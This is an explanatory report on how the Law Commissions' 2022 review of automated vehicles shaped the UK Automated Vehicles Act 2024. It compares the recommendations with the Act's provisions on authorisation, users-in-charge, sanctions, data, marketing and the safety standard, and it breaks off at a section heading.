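# How the Law Commissions' joint review shaped the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

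## The joint review and the passage of the bill

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, regulates self-driving vehicles on roads and in other public places in Great Britain. Most of its policy comes from a review that the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, the Law Commission (together "the Commissions"), completed in January 2022. Their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), made 75 recommendations. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the official guide to the text, the Act "implements the recommendations" of that review. It implements most of them, but ministers also changed some, added provisions of their own and left a great deal to later regulations.

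### Why existing law did not fit

To promote law reform, Parliament set up two Law Commissions in 1965, one for England and Wales and one for Scotland, which has its own legal system. They can only recommend changes; governments decide whether to legislate. In 2018 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), a unit that the transport and business departments then shared, asked them to review the law on automated vehicles together. CCAV is now part of the Department for Transport and runs the programme for carrying out the Act.

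British road law assumes that a vehicle has a driver, who bears most of the legal duties connected with driving. If nobody is driving, nobody bears those duties. The Commissions also saw a problem in how the law separates vehicles from the people who use them. One set of rules governs how manufacturers design vehicles, and another governs how drivers behave. International law is divided in the same way. At the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, one working party handles technical requirements for vehicles and another handles road safety. An automated driving system fits both categories because it is equipment in a vehicle and also determines how the vehicle behaves in traffic.

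The Commissions also concluded that regulators would have to keep monitoring automated vehicles in use, because the rules of the road change. Regulators traditionally assess a vehicle before it goes on the road, but the Highway Code, the official guide to those rules, changed 14 times between 2016 and 2019. A vehicle that drove legally when it was approved might not do so three years later.

CCAV's terms of reference covered who should count as the "driver" or responsible person, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between a system and its human user, public transport, interference with vehicles and the protection of other road users. The Commissions were not asked to consider whether automation is a good idea. The review also excluded data protection, cybersecurity and land use because the government was handling them itself, although the Commissions made limited recommendations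 on data and security where their scheme could not work without them. This was the first time the two bodies had been asked to write reforms for a technology not yet in common use.

### Three consultations and no draft bill

The review included three consultation papers, whose dates are listed on the Scottish Law Commission's project page, *Automated vehicles*. The first, published on 8 November 2018, covered safety before and after a vehicle goes on sale, liability, and road rules. It drew 178 written responses. The second, published on 16 October 2019, covered passenger services with no responsible person on board and drew 109 responses. The third, published on 18 December 2020, set out a whole regulatory framework and drew 117. The papers drew 404 responses in total, in addition to more than 350 meetings. The Commissions said the work took over three years, while ministers later called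 it a four-year review.

Some of those responses changed the scheme. In the second paper, the Commissions had proposed a national licence for operators of driverless passenger services, separate from the rules for freight and private vehicles. Many consultees found the distinctions too complex to apply, so the Commissions replaced them with a single licensing scheme for every vehicle that travels without a responsible human inside. In the third paper, they had named the accountable company after the automated driving system. Consultees objected that nobody can judge the system's safety separately from the vehicle's, so the Commissions renamed the company the authorised self-driving entity to reflect its responsibility for the whole vehicle.

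The Commissions published no draft bill, although Law Commission reports often include one. The report has 14 chapters and three appendices (acknowledgements, terms of reference, and the current law on misleading marketing). The Commissions published it with a summary, a shorter overview, an analysis of responses, an impact assessment and two background papers. They thanked a member of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, whose lawyers draft government bills, for his input, but the government still had to turn the recommendations into clauses.

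The Commissions left open the wording of the new Act and also some of its substance. Under their recommendations, the Act would name no agency as regulator. It would give the powers to the Secretary of State for Transport, who would pass them to a suitable body. The Commissions expected that, at first, the Vehicle Certification Agency would decide which vehicles may drive themselves and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency would supervise them afterwards. Ministers would set the safety standard, and other details would go into secondary legislation, the regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. The Commissions accepted that this gave regulators and future policy makers more discretion "than might be expected in a more mature industry", but defended it because the technology might develop quite differently from how they imagined. Since the report contained no draft clauses,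 a difference in wording between it and the Act is not, on its own, evidence of a change in policy.

### The basic terms

The scheme centres on authorisation, the decision that a vehicle may legally drive itself on roads in Great Britain, which moves responsibility for the driving away from the person inside. The authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) is the company, typically a manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how an authorised vehicle drives. A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who can take the controls but is not driving while the self-driving feature is on. A no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator is the licensed company that oversees vehicles travelling without a user-in-charge. A transition demand is the vehicle's signal that the user-in-charge must take over within a set time.

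One car may need all of these. The Commissions gave the example of a car with a motorway feature, which requires a user-in-charge, and a valet parking feature, which does not. On the motorway, the person in the driving seat can stop watching the road but must hold a licence and be fit to drive, because the car may issue a transition demand when it leaves the motorway or, if its system cannot cope with snow, when snow begins to fall. If the car speeds while driving itself, the regulator deals with the ASDE. The user-in-charge keeps the duties that don't involve steering, braking or watching traffic, such as insuring the car, paying tolls and making sure that children wear seat belts. When the car parks itself with nobody at the wheel, a NUIC operator must oversee it.

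### What the 2018 Act had already settled

The Commissions could largely leave alone the question of who pays the victim of a crash, because Parliament had answered it in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, whose insurance provisions came into force on 21 April 2021. Milligan (2024) explains in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that section 2 makes the insurer directly liable to people who suffer loss in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The Law Commission stressed in *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, its news release on the joint report, that victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Under section 3 the insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. Under section 5 it can then recover its money from whoever was responsible for the accident, so any dispute about a faulty sensor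 or a bad software update takes place between companies, after the victim's claim.

The 2018 Act did not change the rules on when a driver, a manufacturer or anyone else is at fault. It also required the Secretary of State to keep a list of vehicles capable of safely driving themselves. The Act applied only to vehicles on that list, which was still empty in August 2022. The Commissions judged the liability rules "good enough for now" and recommended that authorisation replace the list. They asked the government to arrange compensation for people hurt by uninsured automated vehicles. They also wanted product liability law, which is poorly suited to software, to be reviewed for all products and not just vehicles.

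### The government's response of August 2022

Ministers responded formally in the policy paper *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (2022). They promised a new legislative framework based on the recommendations and planned to include it in a wider Transport Bill. They accepted the main structure: authorisation, the ASDE, the user-in-charge and that person's protection from prosecution, licences for NUIC operators, permits for passenger services, and new offences for companies that mislead the regulator or market driver assistance as self-driving. They also backed an independent unit to investigate collisions.

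The Department for Transport (2022) disagreed with the Commissions only over details, which it discussed in an annex. The Commissions had wanted the new Act to establish a panel to advise on access for older and disabled passengers. The department promised an identical panel but declined to put it in legislation "for the moment". It narrowed the marketing offences to exclude sales of technology between businesses, because only the end user is at risk of trusting a car to drive itself when it needs monitoring. It went further than the Commissions on breaches of traffic law. Officials doubted that investigators could always show that a self-driving feature had caused a breach, particularly in the early years, and proposed letting the regulator penalise a company on evidence that the vehicle was driving itself at the time.

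The department also widened the list of an ASDE's continuing duties and made explicit that an authorisation could carry conditions. For example, a company without enough evidence of safe driving in the dark could still get an authorisation that excluded night-time. On all these points except the panel, the department recorded that it had reached its view in discussion with the Commissions. Some of the differences between the joint report and the later bill therefore reflect rethinking that the Commissions took part in, rather than a rejection of their advice.

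Ministers left much to further consultation: what "good repute" should mean for an ASDE, what a company's safety case must contain, how appeals would work, and which data insurers would receive. Product liability lay outside the transport department's remit, and the department said only that it would engage "more widely with government" on the subject. Ministers opened a separate consultation on how safe self-driving vehicles should have to be. They planned to take a bill through Parliament in 2022–23 and have the whole framework in place in 2025.

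### Through Parliament

The government paused the Transport Bill, which delayed the legislation on self-driving vehicles. That legislation returned as a separate bill, which the King's Speech announced on 7 November 2023, according to Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act* (2023). The bill started in the House of Lords the next day. The dates below come from Westminster Brief's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

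| Stage | House of Lords | House of Commons |
|---|---|---|
| First reading (formal introduction) | 8 November 2023 | 20 February 2024 |
| Second reading (debate on the principle) | 28 November 2023 | 5 March 2024 |
| Committee (detailed scrutiny) | 10 January 2024 | 19 March 2024 |
| Report | 6 February 2024 | 1 May 2024 |
| Third reading | 19 February 2024 | 1 May 2024 |
| Lords consider Commons amendments | 8 May 2024 | |

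No main party opposed the bill in principle. At the Lords second reading, whose official record appears in Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2023), the Conservative minister Lord Davies of Gower thanked the Commissions for "such a robust set of foundations". Lord Tunnicliffe promised Labour's support but called the regulations "bare-bones". He wanted a plan for the years when automated and ordinary vehicles would share the roads, pressed ministers to talk to trade unions about jobs, and asked why the bill did not cover delivery robots.

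The Liberal Democrat Baroness Bowles of Berkhamsted worried that duties to disclose information would deprive small software firms of data they could otherwise sell. She also doubted that a simple time limit could settle when a person becomes responsible again after a transition demand, since someone who looks up from reading may need longer at a complicated junction than on a straight road. Finally, she asked how anyone would prove that the vehicles were safer. British roads have about five deaths per billion miles, she said, so a sample of 50 deaths would take 10 billion miles of driving. She thought the 100 to 500 vehicles then available would need 20 to 100 years to drive that far. On her own assumptions the correct figure is ten times higher, 200 to 1,000 years, which strengthens her point.

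In the Commons the Transport Secretary, Mark Harper, said that the Commissions' recommendations "now underpin this legislation". The record reproduced in Street Guide's *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024) shows that he faced questions from his own party as well as from Labour. Richard Fuller, a Conservative, asked whether putting safety first would hold back economic growth. Iain Stewart, the Conservative chair of the Transport Committee, asked whether people who drove less would be able to cope when a car handed back control in difficult conditions. Labour's Clive Efford asked whom the software would protect if it had to choose between a passenger and a pedestrian, and Harper answered that Parliament could not legislate for every such case in advance. Labour's front bench was more supportive than it had been in November, since the government had accepted a higher safety standard during the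 Lords stages. In Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill Debate*, Bill Esterson gives much of the credit for that change to his Labour colleagues Lord Tunnicliffe and Lord Liddle. Alongside these debates there was a dispute over legislative consent, the Scottish Parliament's agreement to a UK bill that touches devolved matters.

The last exchange between the Houses was minor. According to the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill returns to the Lords* (2024), peers considered Commons amendments on 8 May about the powers of Welsh ministers, traffic regulation in Wales and money received by a traffic commissioner. Both Houses agreed the text, and the bill received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. The substantive provisions did not come into force immediately, because section 99 lets the Secretary of State decide when they do. As Milligan notes, the government suggested in its announcement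 on the day of Royal Assent that self-driving vehicles could be on the roads as soon as 2026, a year later than ministers had hoped in August 2022.

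## How the recommendations were carried into the Act, and where it departs from them

Later in its notes on the Act, the Department for Transport says more cautiously and more accurately that the Act "largely reflects" the Commissions' recommendations. The Act often gives ministers a power to make a rule where the Commissions had wanted the rule itself. The main groups of recommendations compare with the Act as follows.

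| Subject | Recommendations | Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving test | 2 | ss. 1, 7 | Close match |
| Safety standard | 6, 7 | ss. 1, 2, 38 | Became a statement of safety principles |
| Technical approval, including cybersecurity | 5, 8, 33 | s. 91 | Power to amend existing rules |
| Authorisation and the ASDE | 9–16 | ss. 3–6, 10, 11 | Close match, but no mention of safety cases or equality impact assessments |
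| Appeals against authorisation decisions | 17 | s. 11, Sch. 1 | Partly left to regulations |
| Monitoring and enforcement | 18–29 | ss. 8, 14–23, 28–40, Sch. 1 | Mostly a match |
| Collision investigation | 32 | ss. 60–77 | Match, with a wider remit |
| Marketing | 34–38 | ss. 78–81, Sch. 5 | Word list left to regulations |
| User-in-charge | 39–48 | ss. 46–54 | Similar result, different drafting |
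| NUIC operators | 50–60 | ss. 12, 13, 53 | Offence in the Act, licensing left to regulations |
| Passenger permits | 61, 62 | ss. 82–90 | Mostly a match |
| Accessibility panel and national standards | 63, 64 | None | Not in the Act |
| Safety information offences | 65 | ss. 20, 24–27 | Close match |
| Interference with vehicles | 66–69 | ss. 54, 55, Sch. 2 | Close match |
| Product liability, uninsured vehicles | 71, 72 | None | Not in the Act |
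| Data for insurers | 73–75 | ss. 14, 42 | Power instead of a duty |

### The test and the two stages

Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it is designed or adapted so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This test is close to recommendation 2, but the Act says more openly than the Commissions did that "legally" requires only an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Secretary of State applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass only for motorways in daylight.

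The Commissions also wanted to exclude any vehicle that relies on the person inside to notice trouble without a transition demand. Users are expected to react to "obvious circumstances" under German law and to emergency vehicles under French law. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the industry's levels of automation, suggests they should respond to evident failures such as a burst tyre. The Commissions rejected all these exceptions because someone with a hearing impairment or loud music on may miss a siren, and even attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a blow-out. The Act doesn't list such cases, but the department likewise reads section 1 to mean that a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if it needs someone to watch the road and step in.

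Recommendations 8 to 13 set out two stages, technical approval and authorisation. Technical approval shows that a vehicle meets engineering standards, many of them international, and nobody can register the vehicle without it. Authorisation then determines whether responsibility for the driving moves away from a human driver. Section 91 of the Act lets the Secretary of State amend the existing approval rules so that, for instance, a vehicle with no driver's seat can comply. Section 3 requires a vehicle to pass the self-driving test and meet any requirements in regulations before it can be authorised. Recommendation 10 would have made technical approval a condition of authorisation, but section 3 leaves it to regulations whether to require this.

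Each authorisation must identify the features that can drive the vehicle, how to switch them on and off, where and when they qualify as self-driving, and whether they need a user-in-charge. Section 6 requires ministers to make rules so that every authorised vehicle has an ASDE, which should be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing.

### A speeding car on the motorway

The Commissions wrote that a user-in-charge "will no longer be a driver". The Act reaches much the same result while still treating the user-in-charge as a driver. For example, a woman who joins a motorway in a car with an authorised user-in-charge feature is an ordinary driver until she switches it on, when section 46 makes her the user-in-charge. Under section 49 she still counts as the driver for the purposes of any legislation, but section 47 gives her immunity from offences arising from the way the car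 drives.

A user-in-charge is legally the driver, and her immunity does not extend to her condition or qualifications. The ordinary offences therefore apply if she is drunk, disqualified or otherwise unfit, so the Act did not need the separate offences in recommendation 40. The department adds that she must stay awake and may not use a mobile phone, but the Act does not create the new offence of sleeping as a user-in-charge that the Commissions had wanted (recommendation 4).

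The car now does 80 miles an hour where the limit is 70. The woman commits no offence, though if prosecutors charge her she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. The car has committed a "traffic infraction", which section 44 defines as anything that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The Secretary of State can respond by taking action against the ASDE:

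- A compliance notice (section 34) orders the company to take steps that make similar infractions less likely, such as correcting its software.
- A redress notice (section 35) orders it to put right or compensate for any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that the speeding caused to road users.
- A monetary penalty (section 36) has a maximum that ministers must set in regulations and may link to turnover.
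- Under section 8, the Secretary of State can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, for example by confining the feature to slower roads.

The company normally has a chance to respond before any of these takes effect, and it can appeal to a tribunal. In urgent cases the Secretary of State can suspend the authorisation first and hear the company afterwards. Recommendation 21 would have limited sanctions to infractions that the self-driving feature caused. The Act requires only that the feature was on, as the department had proposed in 2022. The ASDE escapes these sanctions if a NUIC operator's failure was the sole cause of the infraction, which cannot happen on this journey. Recommendation 24 also included warnings and "restorative conferences", but the Act contains neither.

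Some miles later, heavy snow begins and the car issues a transition demand. Section 7 requires ministers to make rules ensuring that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge, with particular regard to people with disabilities, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. Until that time runs out, the car must keep driving safely and legally. If it speeds again during this period, the ASDE is still answerable and the woman is still immune. The Act doesn't set the number of seconds. The Commissions had found reviews suggesting that ten might be enough, but they wanted each ASDE to justify its own figure to the regulator. The Act therefore leaves Baroness Bowles's doubt about whether a simple time limit could work to be addressed in the regulations and the assessment of each vehicle.

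The woman ignores the demand and keeps reading. When the time is up, the car must alert her again, and she loses her immunity from driving offences (section 48). The car must also cope safely without her, which the Commissions took to mean at least a controlled stop in its lane. A court cannot treat her as having done what the car did by itself, so a prosecution would presumably rest on her failure to take over.

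If the car swerves across the motorway instead of stopping safely, in breach of its authorisation requirements, she keeps her immunity for any resulting offence. Once she produces enough evidence to raise the point, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The breach also gives the Secretary of State grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The ASDE could face a penalty for the swerve as a traffic infraction only if the feature still counted as on. The Commissions wanted it to count as off once the transition period ended (recommendation 39), but the Act leaves this to each authorisation.

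Recommendation 47 would also have protected her if she had taken over in time. She would not have been guilty of an offence that the car had already made unavoidable, as long as she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could. She would have had no immunity if she had tampered with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions.

### Vehicles with nobody at the wheel

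If the same car later parks itself while empty, it has no user-in-charge. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle in this way unless the feature is authorised for it and a licensed NUIC operator oversees the journey, as recommendation 50 proposed. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Parliament added more serious versions of the offence, with a maximum of five years if the vehicle causes serious injury and life if it causes a death.

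Section 12 allows, but does not require, the Secretary of State to create the licensing scheme by regulations that would make operators responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. Operators should meet the same tests of repute, finances and competence as an ASDE. The Commissions also wanted them to run their control rooms from within Great Britain and to submit a safety case (recommendations 51 and 54). The Act includes neither condition, though regulations could impose both.

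### Hidden faults and crash investigations

Regulators will depend heavily on what companies tell them, and the Commissions found that the existing law on fraud, corporate manslaughter and health and safety left gaps. Recommendation 65 therefore proposed offences for companies that mislead the regulator or withhold safety information. Under section 24, an ASDE or NUIC operator commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide such information when regulations or an official notice require it. This duty to disclose is narrower than the one the Commissions proposed, under which a company applying for authorisation would have had to disclose anything relevant to evaluating safety. The Act is wider in another respect, because anyone, including a junior engineer, commits an offence by destroying or altering the information to keep it from the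 regulator.

If the motorway car's ASDE had concealed test results showing that the car misread speed limits, and somebody died in a crash of the kind those results predicted, the aggravated offence in section 25 would apply. It carries up to 14 years in prison for an individual. A senior manager who consented to the concealment would be liable, and so would the person the company had nominated as responsible for the information, unless that person could prove due diligence.

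Sections 60 to 77 of the Act create inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as their counterparts do for air, rail and marine accidents. They can require the police to let them interview a witness, even a suspect, before anyone else does. Their reports may not express an opinion on blame, but may contain findings from which readers could infer it. Recommendation 32 covered only serious, complex and high-profile collisions, whereas the inspectors can investigate any incident on the road that could have caused damage or injury.

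The Commissions had asked for an "independent" unit. Under the Act, the inspectors are civil servants appointed by the Secretary of State, to whom they report, although senior inspectors direct their work. The Act leaves it to regulations whether their reports must be published.

### One minister in place of two regulators

The Commissions referred to an authorisation authority and an in-use regulator. The Act uses neither name and gives both sets of functions to the Secretary of State. This departs little from the recommendations, because the Commissions had expected the Secretary of State to receive the powers and pass them on. Regulations can transfer licensing and the power to issue penalties to the traffic commissioners, who license lorry and bus operators at arm's length from the Department for Transport. The department wanted to be able to align the regulation of automated and conventional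 operators if that proved sensible.

The merger does concentrate power in the Secretary of State, who can both suspend and withdraw an authorisation. The Commissions' in-use regulator could have suspended one but could only have recommended withdrawing it. The Secretary of State also writes the safety principles, chooses which vehicles to authorise and publishes the yearly assessment of how they perform.

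Some of the outside checks the Commissions proposed are weaker in the Act or missing from it. Recommendation 30 would have required the regulator to engage with local traffic authorities, emergency services, road user groups and experts. Under the Act, ministers must consult when they prepare the safety principles or make regulations, but they have no continuing duty to engage with these groups. The Commissions also recommended a process for appealing against authorisation decisions (Recommendation 17). Under the Act, a company that loses an authorisation against its will can appeal to a tribunal, but one that is refused an authorisation can appeal only if regulations allow it.

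### Which words a carmaker may use

Recommendation 34 would have made it a crime to describe unauthorised technology with any of five terms: "self-drive", "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "automated vehicle". It would also have let ministers add more. Section 78 creates the offence but leaves the terms to regulations, so it has no practical effect until those are made. According to Weightmans, a law firm, the list suggested in a consultation that closed on 1 September 2025 dropped "self-drive", added "automated driving" and changed "drive itself" to "driving itself". These changes may matter little, because section 78 also covers terms that closely resemble a listed one. A business has a defence if nobody could reasonably have taken the term to refer to automation, which should protect a firm advertising self-drive van hire.

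Section 79 covers any commercial communication, with or without a listed term, that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A court must assume that such a vehicle cannot, so a manufacturer cannot defend itself by proving that its car can. Both offences carry up to two years in prison and apply to conduct anywhere in the world, as long as the advertiser could reasonably expect the message to reach users in Great Britain. Section 79 gives everyone a due diligence defence, which the Commissions would have allowed only for marketing from abroad (recommendation 36).

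### Data, uninsured cars and faulty software

The Commissions recommended that companies record the time and place of every activation, deactivation, transition demand and detected collision, and keep those records for 39 months (recommendation 73). After a crash, an insurer needs to know whether the car was there and whether it was driving itself, and the person inside may not have been paying attention. Three years is the standard time limit for a claim, and many claims arrive just before it expires, so the Commissions added three months for the insurer to request the data. The UN guidelines for automated lane-keeping systems provide for storage of only about six months. The Commissions thought the burden would be small, since the record is a text file with around 5,000 entries a year. Half of the consultees had supported three years. Others objected to the cost, or thought three years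 too short because an injured child can sue until three years after reaching adulthood.

Recommendation 74 would have required anyone controlling the data to disclose it to insurers who needed it to decide claims fairly. Of the 80 consultees who answered this question, 63 agreed. Insurers feared that without this duty, manufacturers would favour their own insurance partners. Manufacturers feared that insurers would search the data for evidence to use against them in product liability claims.

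The Act includes neither the recommended 39-month period nor the recommended duty, because ministers had left the subject to further consultation. Section 14 allows regulations to require companies to collect information and share it, including with insurers, and the department gives settling claims as an example. The Act also omits the code of practice in recommendation 75.

Manufacturers obtained some protection. Regulations must specify the purpose for which a company has to share information, and section 42 makes it an offence to use that information for another purpose without consent or legal authority. An insurer might therefore be unable to use data supplied for a victim's claim in a later claim against the manufacturer, depending on how the regulations describe the purpose. Section 42 also limits disclosures that would harm anyone's commercial interests, which partly addresses Baroness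 Bowles's concern about small software firms.

The Act has no scheme to compensate victims of uninsured automated vehicles, although every consultee who responded on the point supported one (recommendation 72). The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured drivers, can pay only where there is a claim against a driver. According to Beinsure, an insurance website, ministers promised in 2022 to work with the Bureau on a solution. The Act's closest provision is the redress notice, which helps only if the vehicle committed an infraction or a company broke a regulatory requirement.

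The Act also does not deal with product liability or require the review in recommendation 71. Of the 60 consultees who answered, 42 had agreed that automated vehicles should not have separate product liability rules. The Commissions suggested that one or both of them could carry out a general review of liability for software, but ministers did not commit to one in 2022.

### Older and disabled passengers

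The Commissions recommended an advisory panel that would bring together representatives of disabled and older people, industry and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (recommendation 63), but the department declined to put it into legislation. Ministers could have granted a passenger permit only if the panel thought the service would improve knowledge of how to serve older and disabled people. Section 87 instead requires ministers to consider for themselves whether a service would do this, but they can grant a permit even if it would not. Permit holders must publish reports on how they meet these passengers' needs. The Act does not provide for the national accessibility standards that the Commissions recommended for the longer term (recommendation 64).

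Recommendation 12 would have required every prospective ASDE to submit an equality impact assessment. The Act does not require one, although ministers could add the requirement by regulation. The Secretary of State has a general duty as a public authority to consider equality, but that duty does not require a company to check, before applying for authorisation, whether its vehicle detects some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others.

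### Additions to the review

Section 93 covers a subject outside the 75 recommendations. Local authorities set speed limits, bus lanes, parking bays and road closures through traffic regulation orders, which they have traditionally kept on paper or in separate computer systems, in formats that vary between authorities. Self-driving vehicles need this information to determine which rules apply on a given street. After a 2022 consultation, the government took powers to make authorities in England and Wales supply the details digitally in a common format, including for orders made before the Act. The department plans to allow publication on a shared platform, which ordinary satellite navigation services could also use.

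Parliament also gave the police powers that have no counterpart in chapter 14 of the joint report. Under section 57, an officer who could order a driver to stop can give the same order to the vehicle, using any signal its equipment could reasonably be expected to receive. A car with a user-in-charge may respond by issuing an immediate transition demand and passing the order on to that person. Section 58 allows officers to seize a vehicle that they suspect of committing an infraction or of travelling illegally with nobody in control, but only once regulations on what happens to seized vehicles are in force.

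## The safety standard, from a measurable benchmark to a statement of principles

The self-driving test in section 1 requires a vehicle to be capable of travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The Commissions wanted ministers to publish a standard that regulators could measure vehicles against. Parliament kept the duty to publish and set a minimum level of safety, which the Commissions had left undecided, but it dropped the requirement that the standard be measurable.

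### Three possible standards

In their third consultation paper, the Commissions asked which of three standards automated vehicles should meet. They received 89 responses.

| Answer | Responses |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | 24 (27%) |
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 (25%) |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 (6%) |
| Variations on these, or another approach | 38 (43%) |

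The two most popular answers differ widely, because competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents, whereas the average includes all drivers, even those who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified. Developers and manufacturers tended to favour the lower standard. Five AI, a developer, argued that a company might be unable to meet a higher standard, or to prove that it had, before putting vehicles on the road, and that the public would lose the benefits in the meantime. Several insurers and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents thought people would expect more of a machine. Transport for London wanted vehicles to be safer than any of the three standards required. It pointed out that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in London in 2019, against 575 people in cars. Others proposed improvements on human drivers ranging from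 5% to 75%.

The Commissions saw a particular difficulty with a low standard. Society deals with bad driving by punishing the driver, and courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury on the road. If vehicles only had to match the average, regulators would have to tolerate occasional crashes of the kind drunk drivers cause, with nobody to prosecute.

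The Law Commissions did not choose between the options because they thought the answer depended on which risks the public would accept, which was "essentially a political question". The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scotland's advocates, had suggested that the Secretary of State publish the standard, because a good definition might need more than the single sentence possible in an Act. Many consultees added that politicians should not decide whether an individual vehicle was safe.

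The Law Commissions therefore advised leaving the level of safety to ministers. Recommendation 6 was that the Act should oblige the Transport Secretary to publish a standard "against which the safety of automated driving can be measured", including "a comparison with harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain". Under recommendation 7, both regulators would "have regard to" the standard when exercising their functions.

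The Law Commissions expected the safety standard to require, at a minimum, that automated driving cause fewer deaths and injuries overall than human driving does. The comparison should be with British drivers, because some American states and EU countries have death rates more than four times as high. No existing group of road users should face greater risks than it does now. Ministers could also raise the standard every few years, or compare automated vehicles only with people who were driving legally and sober.

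### From the bill to section 2

In August 2022, ministers had already proposed that self-driving vehicles should behave as well as "competent and careful" human drivers. Of the respondents to the accompanying consultation, 56% supported this and 39% opposed it. Yet the bill introduced in November 2023 did not mention such drivers. Clause 2 required the principles to aim only at making roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers could consult whichever representative organisations they thought fit, and the statement would take effect after 40 days unless either House objected. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the Lords second reading, the minister said the government intended to draft the principles around careful and competent driving, but a later minister could have changed that plan.

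Labour peers wanted the Act itself to set the level of safety. Lord Liddle proposed writing it into clause 1 in place of "acceptably safe standard". He explained in UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* that vehicles should be at least as safe as competent drivers and "not just the average human driver".

The government moved three amendments to clause 2 at report stage on 6 February 2024. They appear in UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments*:

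- The principles must also aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".
- Ministers must consult organisations representing the industry, road users and the cause of road safety.
- Both Houses must approve the first statement before it takes effect.

Lord Berkeley, a Labour peer, proposed a stricter definition. A vehicle would count as safe and legal if a human who drove the same way would pass the practical driving test with no recorded faults. Once enough data existed, ministers could replace this definition with "a quantified measure of the risk per mile travelled". He also wanted road safety to become "significantly better for all road users". Of all the amendments to these clauses, his came closest to the measurable standard in recommendation 6, but his own front bench declined to support it. In Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate*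 (2024), Lord Tunnicliffe called the government's version "structurally sound" because it kept the roles of clauses 1 and 2 separate.

MPs later debated whether to replace "acceptably safe" with a "high" standard and "acceptably low risk" with "very low risk". An opponent of the change argued, in Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024), that courts would have to interpret the new words, whereas the statement would define what was acceptable. The Act kept the original wording, so the statement's content matters a great deal.

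Section 2 of the Act gives that statement a stronger legal status than the Commissions had asked for. They had in mind statutory guidance, which regulators could depart from only for cogent and compelling reasons, and they did not recommend a vote in Parliament. Under the Act, both Houses must approve the first version, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement has effect. When deciding whether a vehicle is safe, the Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to it. Later versions need no vote, although either House can block one within 40 days.

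Parliament also limited ministers' choice of safety level by letting them aim higher than careful and competent driving but not lower. However, section 2 does not require the principles to be measurable or to include a comparison with the harm human drivers cause. The Act departs from recommendation 6 through these omissions rather than by having the minister choose the level.

### The draft of June 2026

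The Department for Transport began with a call for evidence, which ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025 and drew 80 responses. Of the 65 organisations that replied, 11 were safety and road user groups, nine were insurers and seven were developers or manufacturers. No disability group or academic body took part. According to the department's summary of responses, a number of respondents thought careful and competent driving too low a standard. They argued that it implied accepting the current number of deaths and was undemanding for machines that never get tired or distracted. Industry respondents objected that a higher standard would not match emerging international rules and that nobody could measure it. A few doubted that anyone could define even careful and competent driving, since the courts have never set an absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving.

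The department's consultation of 17 June 2026 contains a draft statement with ten principles. Under these, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks
2. stay under control at all times, even when something unexpected happens
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly
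6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and have a strategy for when they may exceed them
10. suit the territory where they operate

Most of these describe behaviour that an examiner could look for. The department chose this approach because, when asked in the call for evidence and six public workshops to describe careful and competent driving, people mostly listed behaviours rather than accident rates. The approach also fits work by two government agencies, which have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles in commercial pilots.

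The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. Neither conclusion is certain. An examiner can observe only a limited number of situations, and some respondents had warned that automated vehicles might get a particular situation wrong every time because they vary less than people do. Even if the vehicles matched careful drivers mile for mile, casualties might not fall if the vehicles mainly replaced such drivers or added a lot of traffic.

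Two of the principles keep part of the Commissions' thinking about comparisons. Principle 10 requires any comparison with human drivers to use data from similar places and circumstances. The data must also represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", which resembles the pool of legal, sober drivers that the Commissions suggested. Principle 6 protects particular groups, but less firmly than the Commissions wanted. Under it, vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group, so it could allow a small increase for cyclists if everyone else became safer. The department's commentary is stricter and rejects any overall improvement that comes at the expense of one group's safety.

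### Why "equivalent", and why no number

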